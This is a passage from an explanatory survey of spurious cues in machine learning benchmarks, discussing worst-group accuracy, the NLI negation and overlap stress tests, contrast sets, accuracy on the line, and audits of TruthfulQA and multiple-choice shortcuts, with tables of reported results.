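One group may also be harder than another for reasons unrelated to the cue. Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues control for this in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026), which studies models that outline a bird in a photo and label it as a land bird or a water bird. They trained one set of models on photos where the background matched the type of bird 95% of the time, and another on the same number of photos where it matched half the time. They tested both on data with equal numbers from all four groups. For one model, the share of bird pixels labelled as the wrong type of bird was 5.7% after balanced training and 12.6% after biased training. The share mistaken for background rose less, from 2.6% to 4.0%. Since the two training sets differed mainly in how often bird and background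 matched, the cue likely caused the extra errors.

A high score on examples that break the cue can also mislead. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), models trained in the ordinary way did worse than chance when the test data reversed an extremely strong cue. A model trained on data with the reversed cue scored exceptionally well on the same test, but only by relying completely on that cue. In the worked example, a predictor that labelled every negated pair an entailment would score 76% on the test with the cue reversed, one point more than g alone, and only its 0% score on negated contradictions would reveal the reliance on negation.

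*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found a trade-off of this kind in two models that answer questions about images. As the share of cue-breaking examples in the fine-tuning data rose, both models became more accurate on cue-breaking examples of types they had not seen in training, but less accurate on ordinary examples. An evaluation that used only the challenge set would miss this drop in accuracy on ordinary examples.

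Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. It is also the lowest accuracy the model can have on any mixture of the groups. It is 0% for the cue-following predictor and 75% for g alone. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that average accuracy can be high while accuracy on some subgroups is unacceptably low.

The group on which a model performs worst is sometimes the one that matters most. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in medical images. The model learned to look for chest tubes, which appeared in many of the images of collapsed lungs because doctors insert them as treatment after the diagnosis. Patients with a collapsed lung and no tube may be a small group in the data, but they are the ones who still need a diagnosis.

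Worst-group accuracy covers only shifts between defined groups, and it may describe a mixture of groups that never occurs in practice. It also tends to be too low in small samples, because the lowest measured score is often low partly by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 75% in each of six groups and the test has 100 examples per group, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 69.5% on average.

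### The negation stress test changes two things at once

The tests so far differ only in how common each group is. The negation stress test, which appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, also changes the sentences within each group. Every hypothesis then contains "not", so the word no longer predicts a label, but A(b, y) may differ from its value on MNLI.

A comparison with Sagawa and colleagues' results suggests how much this matters. Their ordinarily trained BERT was right on at least 66.4% of the pairs in each MNLI group, including entailed pairs with a negation. If the stress test changed only the mixture of groups, a similar model should still recognise about two thirds of the entailed pairs. In He and colleagues' experiment, BERT's F1 on entailment was 2.4, so it recognised fewer than one entailed pair in twenty. The two models came from different laboratories, and the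 laboratories may have counted different words as negations, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The table shows BERT's F1 scores for each label on the negation test and for the entailment label on the other distraction test, which appends "and true is true".

| Training | Negation: entailment | Negation: contradiction | Negation: neutral | Overlap: entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
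| Ordinary | 2.4 | 81.1 | 56.5 | 19.2 |
| DRiFt, hypothesis only | 7.3 | 80.7 | 55.6 | 27.5 |
| DRiFt, bag of words | 17.9 | 81.7 | 55.5 | 18.3 |
| DRiFt, hand-picked features | 4.3 | 80.6 | 55.5 | 15.0 |

BERT's errors differ from those the negation cue would produce. A model that treated every "not" as a sign of contradiction would label all the pairs "contradiction", and its F1 on that label would be about 50. BERT's score of 81.1 is possible only if it labelled at least half of the entailed pairs neutral. Naik and colleagues had found the same surplus of neutral answers in older models.

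DRiFt raised BERT's entailment F1 on the negation test, but only to between 4.3 and 17.9, whereas answering "entailment" every time would give about 50. The hand-picked features brought the smallest gain, even though they include the presence of "not" and had done best on HANS. On the overlap test, two of the three versions of DRiFt lowered the entailment score. He et al. write that all their debiased models improve on entailment, but their published scores improve in only 12 of 18 cases (three models, three versions of DRiFt and two tests).

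Their evidence that the appended phrases also cause covariate shift comes from the biased model that uses only the hand-picked features. A test of negation and overlap should lower that model's performance most, but it still performed fairly well. Its entailment F1 on the negation test was 37.5, far above BERT's 2.4. DRiFt's small gains on this test are therefore weak evidence about whether it removed the negation cue. It may have removed the cue while the odd phrase still caused BERT to make just as many errors.

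*Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) uses hair colour to distinguish two such causes of failure. A model trained only on people with black hair became less confident on people with grey hair, even though hair colour had not distinguished the labels in training. When hair colour correlated with gender in training and the test reversed the correlation, the model's predictions reversed too. Only the second failure is dataset bias as He and colleagues define it. The stress test can produce both failures, and its score doesn't distinguish between them.

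HANS also contains sentences unlike those in MNLI, but their unfamiliarity alone can't explain BERT's scores. The entailed and non-entailed pairs come from similar templates, and BERT failed only on the non-entailed ones.

### Minimally edited pairs

A contrast set pairs existing test examples with slightly edited versions that usually have a different correct label. The topic, style and most of the words stay the same, so a model that fails only on the edited versions probably isn't failing because the text is unfamiliar.

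Such an edit exposes a cue only if it breaks the link between cue and label. For example, the hypothesis "The man is not smiling" contradicts a premise about a smiling man. Deleting "not" turns the pair into an entailment, but it removes both the cue and the label it predicts, so the link remains. The cue-following predictor would get every original right and, by following g, 75% of the edited versions. It would look better than g alone, which would get 75% of the originals and 75% of the edited versions.

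Changing the hypothesis to "The man is not frowning" also produces an entailment but keeps the "not". The cue-following predictor would get every original right and every edited version wrong. A predictor that followed only g would get both right in about 56% of cases if its errors on the two versions were independent, and in up to 75% if they coincided.

Adding a negation can also turn a contradiction into an entailment, as in Hossain and colleagues' example of the man walking his dog. An editor can also change the label without changing the word overlap by swapping two nouns in the hypothesis. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The doctor paid the actor", though both hypotheses use only words from the premise.

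A contrast set changes less than the stress test does, but its score is still an accuracy on a mixture that the editors chose. If every edit reverses the label but keeps the cue, a model that had learned the reversed cue would do well on the edited half. Counting a pair as correct only when the model labels both versions correctly keeps such a model from scoring well overall. Because the edits are small, a contrast set also can't show how a model handles kinds of sentence missing from the original data.

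### Whether accuracy under P predicts accuracy under Q

Evaluators would need fewer special tests if accuracy under P predicted accuracy elsewhere. *Agreement-on-the-Line*, by Baek, Jiang and colleagues, reports that Miller and colleagues (2021) found a strong linear relation between accuracy under P and accuracy under Q on several benchmarks, which they called "accuracy on the line". Developers can use this relation to choose between models, but Baek and colleagues note that it doesn't tell them how accurate the chosen model will be under Q unless they have labelled examples from Q.

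The relation is linear on a transformed scale. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, write it as

Φ⁻¹(accuracy under P) ≈ k × Φ⁻¹(accuracy under Q)

with the difference between the two sides below a fixed limit for every model. The function Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. If k is 2, a model with 84% under P has 69% under Q, and one with 98% has 84%. If k is negative, models that do better under P do worse under Q.

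Accuracy under P and accuracy under Q can rise together across models even when a cue lowers accuracy under Q. Suppose three models take the test in the worked example. The first has a g that is right 65% of the time and follows the cue on negated pairs, so it scores 68% under P and 62% under Q. The second also follows the cue, but its g is right 75% of the time, and it scores 76% and 70%. From these two models, accuracy under P seems to predict accuracy under Q very well. The third has the same g as the second but ignores the cue, so it scores 75% under both, below the second model under P and above it under Q. If most models in a comparison differ in general ability and few differ in their reliance on the cue, the overall trend will be positive even though the cue lowers the accuracy of nearly all of them under Q.

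A test on data from a new source may also leave the cue intact, as the two halves of the MNLI test set seem to do. *Spawrious* (2023) makes this criticism of several image benchmarks. One of them tests on satellite photos from later years, which don't reverse the spurious correlations in the training data.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, generalise this argument by deriving conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features. They show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They conclude that benchmarks with this strong positive relation, including most of the leading ones they examined, are poorly suited to testing for such reliance. According to Stanford HAI, they advise favouring benchmarks without the relation and warn that choosing models by tests unlike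 the intended use may reinforce reliance on spurious features.

The argument succeeds for its stated purpose, because a test that leaves a cue as useful as it was in training can't show whether a model relies on it. But such a benchmark may still estimate accuracy on its own target well, and if similar targets are common, developers have less reason to worry about the cue. A negative relation doesn't prove that there is a spurious cue. *Accuracy on the wrong line* reports that noisy data and nuisance features can be enough to produce such a relation. The choice of models also matters, as the three models above illustrate.

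*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures* looks for the problem inside existing benchmarks. Salaudeen and colleagues trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted test examples each one got right. They then searched for a subset on which models with higher accuracy under P did worse, and checked the result on models not used in the search. For chest X-rays from a new source, the correlation between accuracy under P and accuracy on the shifted examples was 0.86 over all 71,433 images and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. In the text dataset, where models had to classify online comments as toxic or not, the correlation was −0.3 or lower on 25,000 of 52,823 examples. In a dataset of drawings, it was that low on only 250 of 3,929.

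Under the formula for group accuracies, the average can have a positive trend even when some groups have negative ones. Here, the researchers chose the groups because they had negative trends, and the trends alone don't show that a cue is responsible. With two labels, mislabelled examples would also produce a negative trend, because a more accurate model disagrees with wrong labels more often.

Salaudeen and colleagues reply that the correlation is near zero on the most frequently misclassified examples. This is only a partial answer, because almost all models fail on those examples, which leaves little variation to correlate. Better evidence is the medical pattern in the chest X-ray subset, where one category of lung-lining conditions is present in 68% of examples, compared with 61% in the full set.

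Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. The published percentages are for subsets with a correlation of about −0.3, where models that do better on average tend to do somewhat worse. This is a weaker claim than saying the best model does worst.

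Salaudeen and colleagues also tested models trained on large collections of images and text, with no further training on these datasets. On the selected subsets, these models' correlations were positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. The researchers caution against reading this as robustness, because either both sets of data were new to the models, so that neither represents P, or the models had already seen both in training. An evaluator can't tell which test is the shifted one without knowing what the model was trained on.

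### What to report with a score

An evaluation report should name the cue and say how the evaluator detected it. For example, omitting "not" from a list of negation words would change which pairs belong to each group. The report should also state the assumed target Q, at least as the share of each group, because readers can't interpret an average without it. With the accuracy and number of examples for each group, readers can calculate a score for a different mixture. If 30% of pairs contain negations and 40% of those are contradictions, the cue-following predictor would score 0.12 × 100% + 0.18 × 0% + 0.70 × 75% = 64.5%. The report should also describe what else changed between the training data and the test, because this calculation fails if the group accuracies changed too.

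For BERT on HANS, the cue is full word overlap, and Q has 15,000 entailed and 15,000 non-entailed pairs. BERT classifies about 97% of the entailed pairs correctly and 12% of the others. If these accuracies carried over to full-overlap pairs that were entailments 89% of the time, as in MNLI, BERT would score about 88%, and its reliance on overlap would be easy to miss. The sentences also differ, because they come from templates instead of crowd workers. Each half of HANS uses only 15 templates, so its 15,000 pairs provide much less evidence about other kinds of sentence than their number suggests.

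## Whether dataset cues still matter for large pretrained models

He et al. wrote their definition with models like BERT in mind, which learned NLI from one benchmark's training examples. A large language model learns from many kinds of text, and evaluators often test it on a benchmark with few or no solved examples. One view is that this removes the problem, because a model that never trained on SNLI could not have learned its crowd workers' habits. Schwartz and Stanovsky, for instance, favour learning from few or no examples over fine-tuning on large datasets. The opposing view is that the test items still contain cues, and that a pretrained model may have its own shortcuts.

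### What P and Q refer to

For a model fine-tuned on MNLI, the training split and the ordinary test set both come from the same distribution, P. For a pretrained model, P is the distribution of all its training data, T is the distribution of the benchmark's items, and Q is still the distribution of the examples it meets in use. He and colleagues worried about the case where T equals P, because the test then can't reveal a cue that fails under Q.

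If T differs from P, the model has no particular reason to follow the cues in T. It would then score the same on a test that contains the cue as it does under Q, like the predictor in the worked example that follows only g. The score is misleading if the model has learned to associate the cue with the label somewhere else.

A large pretrained model's training data may have included the test items. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, on the web. Across the benchmarks, models tended to be more accurate on items that appear online. Developers may also have trained the model on data made in the same way as the test, or the model may have a general tendency, such as picking the odd one out, that works on many tests.

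Nobody can calculate p(y | b) for such a P, because most pre-training text has no labels and developers rarely publish all of it. Evaluators therefore have to test the model's behaviour to find out whether its answers depend on the cue.

Pre-training may also influence which feature a model uses when its later training data fit more than one. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B on 200 examples of a function of two numbers. In every example, the output equaled both the first number plus 2 and the second number minus 2. They then tested the model on inputs for which the two rules give different outputs, such as 17 and 5, which give 19 under the first rule and 3 under the second. The model followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7% of the time.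 As in Lin and colleagues' proof, the data can't identify the right feature, so the preference must come from the model, the training method or the format of the inputs (Chinese numerals for the first number and English words for the second).

Gao and colleagues also tried adding a sentence of outside knowledge to each training example, naming the relevant number. When tested without the sentence, the model followed the first number 54.2% of the time if the training sentences had named the first, and the second number 51.6% of the time if they had named the second. These figures rose to 96.3% and 100% with a loss that also trained the model to assign low probability to the correct output after a sentence naming the wrong number.

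### Word overlap before and after fine-tuning

An experiment by Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, supports the view that cues come from the benchmark's training data. They first had BERT do NLI without fine-tuning, by filling a blank between premise and hypothesis with "yes", "maybe" or "no". They then fine-tuned it on small samples and tested it on HANS, where every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise.

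| Training examples | HANS, entailed pairs | HANS, non-entailed pairs | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 53.1% | 42.0% |
| 16 | 73.2% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 32 | 98.3% | 3.3% | 46.9% |
| 512 | 100% | 0.1% | 61.4% |

Rajaee and colleagues conclude that the overlap bias comes from fine-tuning, not pre-training. But BERT could barely do the task before fine-tuning (it scored 42.0% on MNLI), so its lack of bias at that point is weak evidence. Thirty-two examples also seem too few to teach such a strong rule from scratch. When the researchers balanced the examples so that the degree of overlap no longer predicted the label, BERT trained on 512 of them still scored 86.8% on entailed pairs and 15.8% on the others, though results varied a lot between runs. Pre-training may have made BERT likely to use overlap once it had labels to connect it to.

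They also found a related bias that HANS can't reveal. They fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI and tested it on SNLI pairs in which the premise contains less than a fifth of the hypothesis's words. BERT was right on 96.7% of the non-entailed pairs but only 55.5% of the entailed ones, so it treated low overlap as evidence against entailment. Three debiasing methods that helped with full overlap did little to reduce this bias.

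Two studies from 2025 still use HANS in the older way, to test models trained on MNLI. The baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS pairs, though only half are entailments. Adding a formal representation of each sentence's meaning to the text made the models answer "entailment" too rarely. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* fine-tunes Llama-2-7B on MNLI and uses HANS to measure its reliance on word overlap. Few HANS results exist for the leading models of 2026, and these studies can't substitute for them because they test what a model learns from MNLI.

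Better pre-training helps models avoid relying on some cues. *UNMASK* reports that RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS after ordinary training on MNLI, 22 points more than BERT. On the online comments, though, its worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, about 3 points lower than BERT's. A plausible reason is that pre-training teaches a model a lot about how word order affects meaning, which HANS tests, but does little to help it distinguish insults from the names of the groups they target.

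In the most recent evidence on negation, the models that Yoon and colleagues tested often gave "not" too little weight. This is a different failure, and it doesn't show whether the models would also take "not" as a sign of contradiction in an NLI pair.

### Presence, exploitability and reliance

The dispute is hard to settle partly because people use evidence for one claim about cues to support another. A cue is present if it predicts the label in a dataset, which anyone can check by counting, without a model. It is exploitable if a model could use it to answer new items correctly. The usual evidence for this is that a model trained on the cue alone or on incomplete inputs, such as a hypothesis-only baseline, does better than chance on items it hasn't seen.

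A particular model relies on a cue only if its answers depend on that cue. Researchers can show this by changing the cue while keeping the correct answer the same, or by comparing accuracy between groups of examples. If a model does well on incomplete inputs, this shows only that it can do well without the missing parts. It may still use those parts when they are present.

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Lateef and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a cue that is present in the images but not used by the model. Chest X-rays often contain a marker showing left or right, and its style can identify the hospital. Suppose a model detects pneumonia from the lungs alone, and an auditor tests it on images from a hospital where one marker usually goes with pneumonia. The model's positive answers will correlate with the marker, so an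 audit based on correlations will report a shortcut, even though removing the marker would not change the model's answers.

A model may also rely on a cue that it learned in pre-training but that does not predict the answers in the benchmark. Relying on that cue lowers its score.

### Surface features of true and false answers

TruthfulQA now has a version with 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) described these 1,580 answers by six features, such as the number of negation words, the rate of hedging words and the length. A logistic regression using only these features classified 68.9% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the negation count, its accuracy was 62.5%.

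The audit was repeated on 13 other benchmarks, and the results were compared by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one (0.5 is chance). TruthfulQA had an AUC of 0.715, MNLI 0.641 and SNLI 0.591. The highest was 0.973, for HaluEval QA, a test of detecting made-up answers in which the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. Two benchmarks, BoolQ and PIQA, were close to chance.

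These results show that the cues exist and that a classifier can exploit them when trained on labelled items from the same benchmark. A language model tested without such training has no labelled items from which to learn that longer answers are usually the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues note that 68.9% is above the best score on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard, but add that the two figures measure different things, and the comparison gives no evidence about how the leaderboard models got their scores.

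They also warn against treating the negation cue as a pure artifact, because the questions are about popular misconceptions and the true answer is often a denial. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the negation is usually necessary, since removing it would make the answer false. It would still be dataset bias in He and colleagues' sense when a model is used where true statements are no more likely than false ones to be denials. Namjoo and colleagues reduced the cue by filtering the benchmark down to 476 questions, which lowered the AUC to 0.528.

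### Questions about images, answered without the images

Some benchmarks contain questions about images or videos that a model can often answer from the text alone. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways this happens. A model may have learned the answer in pre-training, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, or it may learn a pattern in the benchmark itself. For example, more than half the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, a test on images, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions about their distance.

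To tell these apart, Brown and colleagues divided each test set into five parts. They trained a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers in four parts and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had scored every question. They compared these scores with the model's scores before this training, which reflect what it already knew. The scores combine the probability of the correct option with a measure of closeness for numerical answers.

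| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the other parts |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

The large gains from training are on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, whose questions come from templates. MMMU's questions require specialist knowledge, and training on them didn't help. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, probably by relying mostly on knowledge. A test without training isn't enough, as a comparison with MMStar shows. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, about the same as on MMStar, but training raised its score by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and only 5.4 on MMStar.

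Brown and colleagues present this test of exploitability as an audit of the data. A model under evaluation never sees the answers to the test, but it may train on questions from the same templates, in which case T is again close to P. When Brown and colleagues fine-tuned the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 such questions, its score on VSI-Bench rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the videos and from 25.9 to 44.7 without them. The model had therefore learned to answer many more questions from text alone. It may also have ignored the videos when it had them, but this is less certain because the two gains could come from different questions.

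They next removed the 54% of questions that were easiest to guess from the answer statistics. The fine-tuned model's score fell to 32.0 without videos and 48.7 with them. The gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4 on average, so more of the score on the remaining questions depends on seeing the video.

### Answering from the options alone

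The multiple-choice counterpart of a hypothesis-only baseline is a model that sees the options without the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 language models this way on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, where random guessing gives about 25%.

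They argue that much of this apparently strong evidence of cues may instead reflect knowledge and sensible inference. They sorted 180 written explanations from three models by the strategy each described. Some used a shallow cue, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, eliminated false ones or worked out what the question must have been. When a model guessed the question on ARC, its guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases it then answered correctly, but only 9% of those it answered wrongly.

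An explanation may not reflect how a model chose its answer, and the benchmarks may have leaked into the pre-training data. In one of three checks on the explanations, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger planted obvious cues in the options and found that the explanations mentioned them. They treat the explanations only as soft evidence, which is reasonable and is enough for the objection. A model that can reconstruct and answer a question about recycling from four options, each a piece of rubbish, could presumably also answer the question when shown it, so its score on the full item isn't inflated in the way that BERT's MNLI score was.

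The *BenchMarker* audit builds this objection into its definition of a shortcut. It counts an item as flawed only if a majority of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answer it correctly from the options alone, and the question inferred from those options differs in meaning from the real one. By this standard, one of the 12 benchmarks had shortcuts in 21% of its items. GPT-5 judged whether the questions matched, and it agreed with human judgments 82% of the time. The standard is imperfect, because a model could infer the wrong question and still choose correctly by recognising the only true statement among the options. The audit shows that current models can exploit the items without being trained on them, which the TruthfulQA classifiers don't show, but it doesn't measure what the models do when they also have the question.

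Changing a test item can show which cue a model used. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the bottle. This is direct evidence that the model relied on that cue, but only for one item and only when the question was missing.

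*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) comes closer to ordinary use. It tested 27 language models on 15 benchmarks and varied when the models saw the answer options. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance in use if the models reasoned only before seeing the options. People rarely supply candidate answers when they ask a model a question, so the options are information that is present under T and absent under Q. Eliminating wrong options is a legitimate way to take a test, but the resulting score may overestimate accuracy on open questions.

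Audits can also use a model's probabilities instead of its answers. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, measured how evenly three small language models spread probability over the options they didn't choose. An uneven spread might mean that some wrong options are too weak to compete. But scores for individual items barely correlated between models, so they seem to depend heavily on the model. Song and Park therefore use the measure only to compare whole benchmarks, not as proof of a flaw.

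### Changing the cue to test reliance

*UNMASK* measures a pattern's presence by an odds ratio, the odds of a label when the pattern occurs divided by the odds when it doesn't. It measures a classifier's reliance on the pattern by how much the classifier's probability for that label changes when an edit removes the pattern. The table shows four of the ten patterns it found in MNLI, with the change for BERT in percentage points.

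| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over half the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 |

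The last pattern has the highest odds ratio of the ten, but *UNMASK* lists it as the one that neither BERT nor RoBERTa relies on. The paper cites this as evidence that models don't always rely on strong associations in the data. That conclusion is right, but this pattern is a poor example of it. The change of 7.4 points is almost as large as the one for negation, so the pattern must have failed the significance test. It occurs in only 1% of contradictions, which left few examples to edit.

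Removing any of three patterns that BERT relied on changed RoBERTa's probabilities by less than 3 points, and the confidence intervals included zero. In film reviews, words such as "superb" and "stupid" had odds ratios of about 5 on average, but removing them changed a BERT sentiment classifier's predictions by less than 1 point. The edits had to preserve the review's verdict, so the classifier could still find it in the rest of the text.

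The edits often remove several patterns at once, so each figure is an upper limit on the effect of one pattern. In a check of 100 edits, 94 had kept the correct label. The classifiers are also small models fine-tuned on the data that contain the cues. *UNMASK* applies its first steps to a newer dataset too, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers for training language models. It found associations with length, formatting and apologetic refusals there but didn't test a model on them, so this result shows only that the associations are present in the data.

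Photos are harder to edit than sentences, so Janizek and colleagues examine the tested model's internal activations instead. They use a separate model to score how strongly each image shows a concept, such as "red", and find the direction in the activations that best predicts this score. They then calculate how much a small step in that direction would change the tested model's answer.

To check the method, the researchers fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B, an image-and-text model, on artificial images in which one feature was positively correlated with the label and another was strongly negatively correlated with it. In the audit images, both features were positively correlated with the label. Their method correctly identified the direction of the second feature's effect in 92% of 60 trials, compared with 18% for a method based on correlations. The correlation-based method scored well below chance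 because the second feature's correlation with the label was reversed in the audit images, as it might be in data from a new hospital. The researchers' method failed on features that concern position in the image, such as left or right, and they excluded these from the trials.

In the medical application, models classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. Earlier researchers found that GPT-4o did about equally well on light and dark skin when given no examples, but did better on dark skin and worse on light skin after they added solved examples to the prompt. So a few examples in a prompt can have some of the effects of a training set. Janizek and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller open model. They used their method to suggest which visual features the model depended on, and report confirming these by altering the images. This is evidence of reliance on those features only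 for the open model, because the method needs access to a model's internals and can't run on GPT-4o.

In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues tested whether a language model relies on a dataset cue under almost exactly the shift that He and colleagues defined. Llama 3.1 8B read artificial case histories and chose among five diagnoses for each. Some histories included an early suggestion of a diagnosis, which added no clinical evidence. The suggestion was correct in 70% of these cases in training but always wrong in the test. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model diagnosed 65.8% of the test cases correctly without the suggestion and 37.0% of the same cases with it.

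The size of the drop makes sense given the rule from the worked example. In training, the suggestion was right slightly more often than the model was using the evidence alone, so following it was the better bet on many cases under P. Fine-tuning may not be the only cause, since a language model may already tend to accept a suggested diagnosis. Telling the model in every training example to treat suggestions as hypotheses raised its accuracy on the misleading cases to 43.7%, and the loss that had worked on the two-number task raised it to 45.2%. An instruction that described both the right approach and the wrong one lowered accuracy to 20.7%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five diagnoses.
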